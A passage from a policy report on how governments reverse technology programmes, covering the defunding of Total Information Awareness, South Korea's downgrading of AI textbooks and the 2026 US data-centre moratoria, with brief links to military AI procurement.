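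Kraus finds it hard to imagine the Pentagon turning back now, especially if the law stays permissive. Google and Microsoft could decide only what they would sell, while Congress decides whether the Pentagon has money to buy it from any supplier. Maven's new status gives legislators a large, clearly labelled sum to debate.

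## A legislature ends funding: Total Information Awareness, 2002 to 2003

In September 2003 the US Congress ended Pentagon funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research programme meant to find terrorists by searching computer records of everyday transactions. This was a little over ten months after the public controversy began. Congress exempted some of the software from the funding ban, and at least part of TIA continued in the intelligence agencies for another year or more.

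### Looking for terrorists in everyday records

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 under John Poindexter. Poindexter, a retired admiral, had lost his job as President Reagan's national security adviser in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

Poindexter reasoned that people planning an attack have to apply for visas, rent cars and buy plane tickets, and that these transactions leave records. The 11 September hijackers had taken flying lessons and bought one-way tickets with cash. Each act was legal, but together they might have looked suspicious to somebody who could see them all. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that TIA's software would search everybody's records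 for suspicious patterns and then identify the people who fitted them, whereas investigators usually start with a suspect and look up that person's records.

Nearly all of the people the software flagged would be innocent. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a briefing for legislators from March 2003, gives the example of a database of a million entries, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists. If the software catches 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else, it flags 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 innocent people, so investigators have to check 200 leads for each terrorist they find. Experts thought the number of terrorists in the country was in the hundreds. With 500 in the database, investigators would have to check 2,000 leads for each one. DARPA replied that it would flag people only after several different checks, which could reduce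 the errors considerably if the checks didn't all make the same mistakes.

TIA was a collection of 16 research projects, some older than the office that ran them. They included data mining (searching large databases for patterns), machine translation, war games and software to help analysts work together. DARPA asked for $137.5 million for them in fiscal year 2003, including $10 million to combine them into a prototype. Officials tended to quote the $10 million and critics the larger sum, so they already disagreed about what TIA included.

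### From restriction to ban

The controversy began in November 2002. On the 20th Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon official in charge of buying technology, discussed the programme at a press conference, and that month Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked for an audit. *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says that conservative groups such as the Eagle Forum shared the ACLU's concerns. These unlikely allies united against the programme, whereas DeLeon had found that such alliances often form to save one.

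Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, announced an amendment on 15 January 2003. The Senate adopted it unanimously on 23 January as part of a large spending bill, and both chambers approved the bill on 13 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Under the amendment, TIA's research money would stop after 90 days unless the administration sent Congress a detailed report by then or the president certified that stopping the money would endanger national security. The amendment also barred agencies from deploying any part of TIA, or transferring it to another agency, until Congress had specifically authorised and funded the step. Research could continue, and military operations abroad and intelligence work against foreigners were exempt.

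DARPA met the deadline with its report of 20 May, which renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, keeping the initials TIA. Wyden complained that the report did not explain how TIA would protect law-abiding people's private information, according to InternetNews' *Wyden Introduces Personal Data Disclosure Bill*.

By July the House wanted to renew Wyden's restrictions, which were due to expire on 30 September, while the Senate's version of the 2004 defence spending bill also cut off research. CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program* reports that Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, backed the ban and that its Republican chairman, Ted Stevens, tacitly approved. The administration objected that the ban would take away a potentially important tool against terrorism.

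Later that month Wyden and another senator publicised FutureMAP, a part of TIA meant to predict coups and assassinations by letting people bet on them. DARPA closed it the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned. Senators had already proposed the ban before FutureMAP became news, but the publicity probably helped the ban survive negotiations with the House.

The negotiators chose the Senate's version. The House passed the bill by 407 to 15 on 24 September, and the Senate passed it by 95 to 0 the next day. President Bush signed it on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization and Appropriations for FY2004*, and the new fiscal year began on 1 October. Decision time was 314 days from Aldridge's press conference, or 258 days from Wyden's announcement in January. The ban on new funds applied at once.

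### Why a spending law was faster

Senator Russ Feingold introduced a separate bill to restrict data mining on 16 January 2003, the day after Wyden announced his amendment. Wyden's restrictions had become law by the time the Congressional Research Service published its March briefing, but Feingold's bill was still a proposal. That summer Wyden introduced an ordinary bill to make federal agencies explain what they did with personal data, but it did not become law. In early 2004 he was still trying to get the executive branch to tell Congress about all its data mining.

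Congress can delay an ordinary bill indefinitely, but it has to fund the armed forces every year, so a senator who adds a clause to the defence spending bill gives that clause a deadline. The president also has to accept or veto the whole bill. Bush's administration disliked the TIA clause, but to block it Bush would have had to reject $368 billion for the Pentagon while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

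Members of Congress faced the same choice. The Senate's vote of 95 to 0 was on the defence budget, so it is poor evidence of what senators thought about TIA. House members also had little time to study the clause. Voteview's *108th Congress > House > Vote 511* (2003), part of a database of roll-call votes, records that the negotiators filed the final text on the day the House passed it.

Wyden showed how easily one senator can delay other legislation. In *Intelligence Authorization*, a Senate statement (Wyden, 2003), he warned in May that he would object to the Senate taking up any bill that might weaken his amendment unless he had time to review it first. Such an objection only delays a bill, but it uses up time that Senate leaders may not want to spend, though they will usually find the time for a defence budget.

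Supporters of TIA thought this procedure was too hasty. In *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) argued that Congress should consider the programme in depth and let DARPA finish its research before deciding. But Congress already had a report it had demanded for that purpose, and there had been ten months of public argument. The exemption, which appeared in the final text that week, received much less public discussion. A new majority could attach a spending ban on government AI to a bill in 2027 in the same way, and would face the same temptation to settle the exceptions in private.

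### Reading section 8131

The ban is section 8131 of the Defense Appropriations Act for 2004, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It begins by barring the government from committing money from "this or any other Act" to TIA. The definition of TIA covers the programme under either of its names, any successor programme at any federal agency, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. If the clause had ended there, moving a component to another agency and renaming it would have been illegal.

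But the ban does not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in a classified annex to the budget. The money for these tools came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget shared by the intelligence agencies. The public text doesn't name the tools, the agency that would get them or the sum, so an ordinary reader can't tell whether the exception covered one project or most of TIA.

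Section 8131 also allows agencies to deploy the exempted tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens. This wording is slightly weaker than that of Wyden's amendment, reproduced in EPIC's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, because it protects only citizens. The amendment referred to "United States persons", a term that in US surveillance law includes permanent residents. Section 8131 also restricts deployment but not research, so an agency could keep developing the tools inside the United States.

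Another difference is that Wyden's amendment barred money from being "obligated or expended", whereas section 8131 barred it only from being "obligated". The government obligates money when it signs a contract and expends it when it pays the bill. On a literal reading, DARPA could still pay for work it had already ordered, so some projects may have continued past 1 October. Others lost their funding abruptly. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp worked for Poindexter's office, said the closure left a seven-figure hole in the company's budget.

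In the statement accompanying the clause, the negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately but let DARPA keep a system for detecting biological attacks, two war-gaming projects and some translation software. They declared that none of these belonged to TIA, although DARPA had previously listed the detection system and one of the war games as parts of it. Without the translation software, the surviving projects accounted for $36 million, about a quarter, of the office's $137.5 million request for 2003.

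### Basketball and Topsail

Journalists soon reported that other parts of TIA had moved to the intelligence agencies. Five months after the vote, the Associated Press reported that these included some of TIA's 18 projects on "evidence extraction and link discovery", citing people with direct knowledge of the contracts (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). These projects were among the most contentious because they involved the data mining that had alarmed the public.

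In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris identified two of the surviving projects and reported that both had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The first was the prototype that joined TIA's tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build it, and continued the work under the name Basketball. The second, Genoa II, which was meant to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, was renamed Topsail.

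The evidence that TIA work continued under the name Basketball is strong. Harris obtained an email in which Brian Sharkey, a Hicks executive, told subcontractors the new name and said that a new sponsor would let them continue much of their previous work. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. A public Pentagon document shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and that a research centre run partly by ARDA was testing it. It describes Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. Harris relied on unnamed sources to identify ARDA as the new sponsor, but the document supports them.

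His evidence on Topsail came from unnamed intelligence sources and a government press release. The release announced a $3.7 million contract in October 2005, two years after the ban, and described Topsail almost word for word as earlier documents had described Genoa II. Officials reuse descriptions, so the match alone would not establish a connection between the two programs, but together with the sources it makes one likely.

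Officials gave Harris little help, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything. The Washington Times (2004) had earlier reported a Defense Department statement that it had not shared TIA's data-mining technology, which is hard to reconcile with what Sniffen's sources said. The National Research Council repeats Harris's account but cites his article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Parts of TIA survived, but Harris overstates this when he says that Congress stopped it "in name only". He traced two of 16 projects, though one was the core of the system, and Sniffen reported that some of the data mining also survived. Lenat's loss shows that not every contractor found a new sponsor. It is also unclear how long the surviving projects lasted. Harris could not establish whether Basketball continued after September 2004, and by early 2006 an Air Force spokesman said that Topsail was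 losing its funding.

### How work survives a ban on a named programme

Congress had to name what it was banning. TIA had a name, an office, a well-known director and a line in a public budget, and a clause in a law could remove all four. But the program also consisted of software, contracts and a few hundred pages of plans, held by researchers who wanted to continue. An agency with its own money could take these over, and the contractor's staff might continue much the same work under a new name.

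ARDA was well suited to this role. It employed only eight technologists, its budget was secret, and the official directory of US government agencies didn't list it. It was also already funding similar research, so a substitute existed before anybody voted on a ban. In September 2002, before the controversy began, it had awarded $64 million in contracts for a programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, and at least six of the contractors also worked for Poindexter. Congress left that programme alone. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) suggests that it escaped partly because it had a low profile and no polarising figure like Poindexter.

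A secret budget also makes it hard for legislators to check what happened to a programme they ended. In 2003 a senior Senate aide told reporters that he could not say which tools had moved, how much money had gone with them or who had received them, because the details were classified. Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet at a hearing in February 2006 he asked intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else". Two of them said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, offered to answer in closed session. Wyden may have known more than he could say in public, but most members of Congress had less access than he did.

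### What Congress meant to keep

The exemption was in the public text of the law, and the lawmakers who wrote it defended it openly, so the intelligence agencies did not trick Congress. Inouye told the Senate that the surviving programmes were important to fighting terrorism overseas and had safeguards for Americans' civil liberties. CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed* reported that Stevens described the agreement as moving the programme out of DARPA without eliminating it. Even the press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Congress to Eliminate “Total Information Awareness”* (2003), said that the intelligence agencies could still use tools developed under TIA.

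On this reading, Congress got what it wanted. Most opponents objected to the government searching Americans' medical, financial and travel records, and section 8131 barred agencies from using the exempted tools for such searches domestically. Harris's documents do not show that anyone broke this rule. He was writing during a scandal over the NSA's eavesdropping on people inside the United States, and he says he found no proof that the eavesdropping used TIA's tools.

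This defence is convincing about what Congress intended, but the public had to trust the agencies to comply. The ban on domestic use also covered only these tools. Lara Flint of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, pointed out in Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* that other agencies and private companies could still do similar research. She wanted general standards for searching personal data, which a ban on one programme could not provide.

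The National Research Council is harsher, concluding that Congress drove the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and freed it from the earlier legal restrictions. The second point is overstated because section 8131 kept limits on deployment, though it dropped the requirements for a public report and for specific approval of each transfer.

When Congress ended TIA's funding, it also ended funding for a project that might have made such searches less intrusive. Teresa Lunt's team at the Palo Alto Research Center in California was developing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between an analyst and a database, hide people's names unless the analyst had authority to see them, and keep a permanent record of every search. *“TIA,” NSA* (2006), a Military.com post about a later article by Harris, reports that ARDA kept up TIA's busy schedule of experiments but abandoned its privacy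 protections and its plan to log how analysts used the system.

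## A new majority undoes a national programme: South Korea's AI textbooks, 2023 to 2026

South Korea's National Assembly voted twice to remove the official status of the AI textbooks that the government was introducing in schools. The first bill passed in December 2024, but the acting president vetoed it. After a presidential election, the Assembly passed a nearly identical bill in August 2025, which took effect ten days later. Because the same legislature attempted the same reversal both times, we can see fairly easily how much delay the veto caused. The case also shows what a reversal can cost when companies have spent their own money on something the government told them would be compulsory.

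### A compulsory product built by private firms

Lee Ju-ho, the education minister, announced a plan for AI textbooks in June 2023, and President Yoon Suk Yeol made it a flagship of his school reforms. The textbooks were programs for laptops and tablets, meant to track each pupil's progress, adjust the lessons to suit, and show the teacher the results. The first reached classrooms in March 2025. They covered English and mathematics in the third and fourth years of elementary school, and English, mathematics and computer science in the first year of middle school and of high school. The ministry originally planned to add Korean, social studies, science and other subjects by 2028. After regional education chiefs asked it to slow down, it dropped Korean and home economics and postponed social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*.

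Private publishers built the textbooks at their own expense, and the ministry certified them. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, a summary of a state audit from December 2025, reports that the ministry told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. The government spent its own money on equipment and teacher training. The auditors put this spending at 1.41 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) from 2023 to 2025, according to Hong (2026), in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*. Korean newspapers often give a figure of over 530 billion won, but 533.3 billion won (about $385 million) was the allocation for 2024 alone, according to Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*.

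The ministry rushed the AI textbooks. Kang Kyung-sook, an opposition lawmaker, said that printed textbooks get 18 months for development, nine for review and six for preparation, while the AI textbooks got 12, three and three. The auditors found that the ministry had run no pilot and had not asked pupils, parents or teachers whether the textbooks should be compulsory. The ministry also issued the detailed technical standards at least three months after opening certification, so publishers had to redesign software they had already started.

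### Objections from teachers, parents and education offices

In November 2024 the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and several civic groups sued the minister for abuse of authority because he was making the textbooks compulsory. According to Rest of World, they complained of weak data protection and of risks to children that nobody had considered. Jang Ha-na of Political Mamas, one of the groups, argued that more screen time weakens children's reading and communication. In a union survey that December, cited by the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers said they felt unprepared. The union was campaigning against the textbooks, so the teachers who answered may not have been typical.

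Regional education offices objected mainly to the price, because the ministry expected them to pay for the subscriptions from their general grants. The Asia Business Daily's *Superintendents* reports that the education chief of South Gyeongsang province told an Assembly hearing in January 2025 that a printed textbook cost about 10,000 won, while the publishers wanted 90,000 to 120,000 won for an AI one. The ministry had proposed 37,500 won a year for each subject. The audit summary gives estimated subscription costs of 336 billion won for 2025 and 1.07 trillion won for 2028.

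Some teachers liked the textbooks. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, told Rest of World that they saved time and helped struggling pupils, though he thought the government should have tested them first and introduced them gradually. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing, a developer of the textbooks, said they could help children in rural areas and those whose families speak little Korean. Lawmakers from Yoon's People Power Party argued that downgrading the textbooks would deprive poorer pupils of opportunities, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'* (2025).

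### December 2024: the law that failed

On 26 December 2024 the National Assembly, controlled by an opposition led by the Democratic Party, passed an amendment to the Elementary and Secondary Education Act that restricted the term "textbook" to printed books and e-books. According to the Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed*, the amendment made AI textbooks "educational materials", which each school's principal could accept or refuse. The change covered even textbooks that the ministry had already certified.

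The Assembly had already impeached Yoon over his attempt to impose martial law that month, which suspended him from office. His veto power passed to the acting president, who by January was Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister. Choi vetoed the law on 21 January at the education ministry's urging. According to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook 'Educational Materials' Law Vetoed*, the ministry said the law would rule out any future textbook that used such technology, might leave families to pay for the materials, and would disrupt schools preparing for March. The ministry also thought the law might violate the constitutional protection of people who had relied on the government, an argument the publishers have since used against the state.

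The opposition could easily pass a law, but overriding the veto required two thirds of the Assembly members present, the same proportion that each house of the US Congress needs to override a president. The Assembly did not vote until 17 April, about six weeks after lessons with the textbooks had begun, and the amendment failed. The Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Act Amendment Bill Automatically Discarded After Rejection in National Assembly Re-vote* (2025) reports that six other vetoed bills failed the same day, including one on company law that won 196 of 299 votes, a few short of two thirds.

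Even so, the failed law had some effect. A few days after the December vote, the council of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, approved 32.9 billion won for AI textbooks instead of the 52.9 billion its education office had requested. An official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Facing 'Educational Material' Downgrade Risk* thought the council had taken the new law into account. In January the ministry, facing growing opposition in the Assembly, dropped compulsory adoption for that year and let schools decide whether to use the textbooks.

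### August 2025: the law that passed

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party, who had promised to reclassify the textbooks, won the early presidential election on 3 June. For several weeks afterwards, the education ministry acted contrary to his promise. The Asia Business Daily's *President Pledged 'Educational Material', Ministry Begins 'Certification'... Discord Over AI Textbook* reports that the ministry kept certifying textbooks for 2026 under the old rules and charging publishers tens of millions of won in fees. Lee Ju-ho, who had launched the programme, was still the minister.

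The Assembly's education committee approved the new amendment on 10 July. The publishers were by then the programme's most active defenders, and on 21 July about 5,000 of their employees and other education technology workers rallied outside the Assembly. Their pressure might have encouraged a sympathetic president to veto the amendment, but the new president had campaigned on the change. The full Assembly passed the amendment on 4 August, and it came into force on 14 August, when the government formally published it.

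| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly passes the law | 26 December 2024 | 4 August 2025 |
| President or acting president responds | Veto after 26 days | Promulgation after 10 days |
| Result | Override fails after 112 days | Law in force after 10 days |

Decision time was 231 days from the Assembly's first vote, or 72 days from the presidential election. The veto accounts for most of the 231 days. If Choi Sang-mok had signed the first law on the day he vetoed it, and it had taken effect immediately, as the second law did, the textbooks would have lost their status 205 days earlier, before the first lesson.

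The delay could easily have been much longer. Yoon's term was due to run until May 2027, and without the martial law crisis he could have kept vetoing the bill until then. The 205 days were the time South Korea took to replace a president who had wrecked his own position. A more secure president's veto might hold for years. This fits Lewis's finding that US agencies were more at risk under one-party control.

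### How a new label took away the customers

The 2025 law made AI textbooks much less attractive to schools without banning them. Schools had been obliged to use official textbooks and had public money to pay for them, but neither applies to educational materials, the category to which the law moved AI textbooks. The Asia Business Daily's *With School Opening Approaching, Political Battles Over AI Textbooks Continue* had reported in January that education offices could not budget for the AI textbooks once they lost their official status. A school that wanted to keep using them might therefore have to pay from its own funds. A computer science teacher told the journalist Choi that it was now "almost impossible to use them in class". Because the ministry had already made adoption voluntary for 2025, the loss of funding probably mattered more that autumn than the end of the obligation.

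The change also stopped the supply of new textbooks, since the ministry suspended its reviews of those meant for later years.

The 2025 law also made the programme harder to revive. The Ministry of Education's *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안* (2023), a draft amendment to the decree on textbooks, had added a definition of digital textbooks and a method for certifying them. A government can amend a decree without the legislature, but the 2025 law moved the definition of a textbook into statute, so a minister who wants to bring AI textbooks back will need a majority in the Assembly. The Korea Times reported that the law would lapse at the end of 2027, but the newspaper seems to have confused it with a school funding law that the Assembly passed the same day. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025) gives that expiry date only for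 the funding law.

### Half the schools carry on

The share of schools using the textbooks fell by about half in the term after the law passed, from 37% in the spring to 19% in the autumn, according to Rest of World, which used figures compiled by Kang. In the autumn, 2,095 schools were still signed up. The education ministry's spring figure was lower, at 32% (3,870 of 11,932 schools), so the two sources probably counted differently.

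Some of the schools that kept using the textbooks had already secured funding for autumn subscriptions when the law passed. The ministry also said it would arrange support for schools that wanted to keep them, but had not decided how, according to Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025). By June 2026 schools were using the textbooks only as reference material. The law set no deadline for schools to stop using them, so the case has no exact end date.

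The law doesn't explain all of the drop, since some of the schools that had chosen the textbooks would presumably have cancelled anyway. The auditors found that, on average, 60% of pupils at these schools never logged in between March and May 2025, and only about 8% used the textbooks on ten or more days. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at these schools, and 85.5% had either never used the textbooks or stopped using them. The reason they gave most often was that an AI textbook was just a digital copy of the printed one, with little added benefit.

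Low use also helps explain why one term in the classroom did so little to entrench the programme in Pierson's sense. Pupils who had never logged in would lose nothing if it ended, and their teachers could go back to printed textbooks without anyone's approval.

The government did not turn against AI in schools more generally. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that the ministry planned a conference on teaching with AI for 13 and 14 August. The law that downgraded the textbooks took effect on 14 August.

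### Who pays for the broken promise

Publishers say they invested 800 billion won, or about $520 million. Park Jeong-gwa, the chief executive of Chunjae Textbook, said each textbook cost 4 billion won to develop and the companies had submitted more than 200, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Invested Hundreds of Billions, No Recovery Possible... Industry Devastated, Restructuring Inevitable*. That comes to about the same total. The companies want compensation, so their figures may be too high.

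The job losses are easier to confirm. Chunjae Textbook began a restructuring in March 2026 that could eliminate hundreds of jobs. Visang Education and i-Scream Edu encouraged staff to leave or moved them to other work, and Woongjin Thinkbig left the AI textbook business. Some companies had started moving staff much earlier. In January 2025, while the first law awaited the acting president's decision, a publisher that had passed certification told The Asia Business Daily that it had moved some of its developers to ordinary textbooks (*Textbook Publishers Face Uncertainty Over Next Year's Investment Plans*). Others kept their teams and waited. The veto may have increased their eventual losses, because they went on paying developers for another seven months.

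Several publishers first went to court in April 2025 to challenge the ministry's decision to make adoption voluntary. In November, publishers and some teachers, parents and pupils filed a constitutional complaint against the August law. They argue that the law was disproportionate and violated the protection of trust, the principle the ministry had cited in January. The Constitutional Court may take two years or more to rule, and its ruling would not by itself compensate anyone. More than ten publishers therefore sued the state on 23 June 2026 for damages of about 200 billion won ($129 million). Hong (2026), in *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch*, reports that Chunjae Education and Mirae N, which probably lost the most, are preparing separate suits, so the total could rise.

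Carhart thought this kind of claim could arise even without a contract, and the publishers have good evidence of a promise. The auditors confirm that the ministry told the publishers in 2023 that adoption would be compulsory. In The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Facing Downgrade to 'Educational Materials'... Publishers Considering Legal Action*, one publisher says that officials repeatedly assured it of textbook status, and that no company would have started otherwise. The minister also said publicly that downgrading certified textbooks might be unconstitutional, which could complicate the state's defence.

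Neither of Hong's reports on the suit includes a reply from the ministry. The ministry could argue that a minister cannot promise what a future Assembly will do, so the companies took an ordinary political risk. It could also say that most schools had turned the textbooks down before the law changed, and that the state should not pay for a product few people wanted. The publishers can answer that schools were free to turn them down only because the ministry had broken its promise. Their argument seems stronger for money they spent before December 2024. It is harder to see why taxpayers should cover what they spent after the Assembly's first vote, when they knew the textbooks might lose their status.

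The threat of compensation was a poor reason to continue the programme, because the state would probably save money even if it had to pay the publishers the full 200 billion won. According to estimates in the audit, subscriptions would have cost nearly 2.5 trillion won from 2026 to 2028, about twelve times the claim. Those estimates assume that the programme would have expanded as planned, and the comparison leaves out any value schools would have got from the textbooks.

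Park warned that companies would no longer enter partnerships with the government. The publishers' behaviour suggests he was exaggerating. They agreed to keep the damages suit quiet, apparently because they still depend on the ministry and schools for business.

### From school software to frontier models

South Korea's government had created nearly all of the demand for AI textbooks by promising to make them compulsory, so it could remove most of that demand by changing a definition. No government controls demand for a frontier model in this way, because most customers chose the model themselves. For example, private customers kept using Claude after the US government removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers.

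The textbooks were also unusually easy to give up. The military analysts who used Claude every day had much more to lose from its removal. If a government had put a tool that useful in every school, a veto that postponed its removal for 205 days would have given teachers time to build their lessons around it, and many might have joined the publishers outside the Assembly.

The publishers' claim for compensation depends on the government having asked them to build the textbooks. A developer that trained a model on its own initiative with investors' money would find it hard to make the same argument if a later law restricted the model. A company that builds a system because a ministry has guaranteed it a market is in much the same position as the publishers. South Korea's education ministry could have limited its liability by running a pilot before it promised anything. It might then have learned,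 before the publishers built 200 textbooks, that most pupils would not log in.

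## Stopping the buildings: data-centre moratoria in New York, Texas and local ballots, 2026

Americans who opposed AI data centres in 2026 could start with a petition to the town council, whereas opponents of South Korea's AI textbooks needed a majority in the national legislature. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for the largest new sites in July, the governor of Texas paused grid connections in August, and on 3 November voters chose tighter limits in 40 of 41 local contests. Officials and voters made some of these decisions within weeks. But the restrictions mostly did not apply to data centres that were already running or under construction, so they will probably take about two years to reduce the computing power available for AI.

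### Why opponents begin with buildings

State or local officials can refuse or delay the zoning, environmental permits and grid connection that a new data centre usually needs, although no town or state licenses the training of a frontier model. Residents can also pressure these officials directly. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data centre, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*.

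HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) describes how the issue moved from planning meetings to state and federal races within one election cycle. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future. The proxy is imprecise, because data centres also store photographs and stream films, and a council that refuses one has no say over the models a company trains elsewhere.

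### New York pauses permits

On 4 June the New York Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act would have barred the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July, 40 days after the Legislature's vote, she instead issued Executive Order No. 62, which began the pause immediately and made New York the first state with a moratorium of this kind.

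The order stops permits, although Semafor reported that it suspended construction. The law firm Davis Polk explains in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) that the department must set aside applications to build or expand data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. By the Texas grid operator's rule of thumb, 50 megawatts can supply about 12,500 homes at peak demand. The pause covers only discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse. Developers can still obtain routine approvals, and local governments can still issue their own permits.

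Hochul exempted any application that the department had declared complete before 14 July. She also exempted facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a research consortium she had launched. The Legislature's bill would have spared fewer projects. National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* describes an exemption for those that had already begun construction.

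Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) explains that the order treats buildings on adjoining sites as one data centre, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a campus into 49-megawatt pieces. The law firm also notes that the order has no end date. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental review, which would take up to a year according to the governor's press release.

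Hochul or a successor could revoke the order without the Legislature's approval. The act was still awaiting her signature in November, according to the campaign group NY Renews (*Gov Hochul*, 2026). Voters had re-elected her by then, which makes an early revocation less likely.

### Two pauses in Texas

Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the state's main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs. In response, ERCOT stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on that same day, and suspended a study of which large users the grid could supply first. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished.

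The pause on environmental permits lasted eight weeks. On 13 November, Abbott's office told the regulator that ERCOT had gathered its information on how the projects would affect communities. Permits resumed by the 16th, before ERCOT had published any findings. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. In late November, a developer could therefore get a permit to build but not permission to draw power from the grid.

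The more than 1,800 projects that some news stories said Texas had released were requests for power, many of which will never become buildings. Together they came to more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record peak demand. In September ERCOT placed only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier.

The grid pause also did not apply to sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generated their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Developers of sites between 25 and 75 megawatts only had to complete a survey. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that within weeks Abbott announced that several big companies had complied with the audit. Sid Miller, the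 state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" without new laws.

The regulator itself had trouble obeying the governor. In October two campaign groups noticed that data centres were still getting some construction permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to check.

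After the permit pause ended, the regulator issued SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The company may have had little time left to get the permit, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

### The local votes of 3 November

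On the morning after the election, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 local measures, using figures from a tracking website, Data Centers on the Ballot. Voters had passed 33 restrictions, six more were heading for approval, one had failed, and five places had not reported results. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later counted 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring limits in 40. Other organisations counted 45 or 47, probably because they defined a data-centre measure differently.

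The campaigning outlet More Perfect Union counted only about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates when it says that voters in all but one of these places banned construction or halted every planned facility. A common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts. Other measures imposed short moratoria or required voters to approve large projects.

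Voters in Ottawa, Kansas, adopted one of the strictest measures, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The developer Lightfield Energy had agreed in December 2024 to buy land there for a 300-acre data-centre site. Residents formed a group in May 2026 and collected enough signatures for an ordinance, but the city commission didn't act on it. Two residents sued, and in October a county judge ruled that voters would decide. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that 71.85% voted yes. Under Kansas law, only another public vote can change the ordinance for the next ten years. The Lightfield project had already ended by election day. City staff had reported in September that the company still hadn't submitted the agreements it owed, and the commission had ended the contract.

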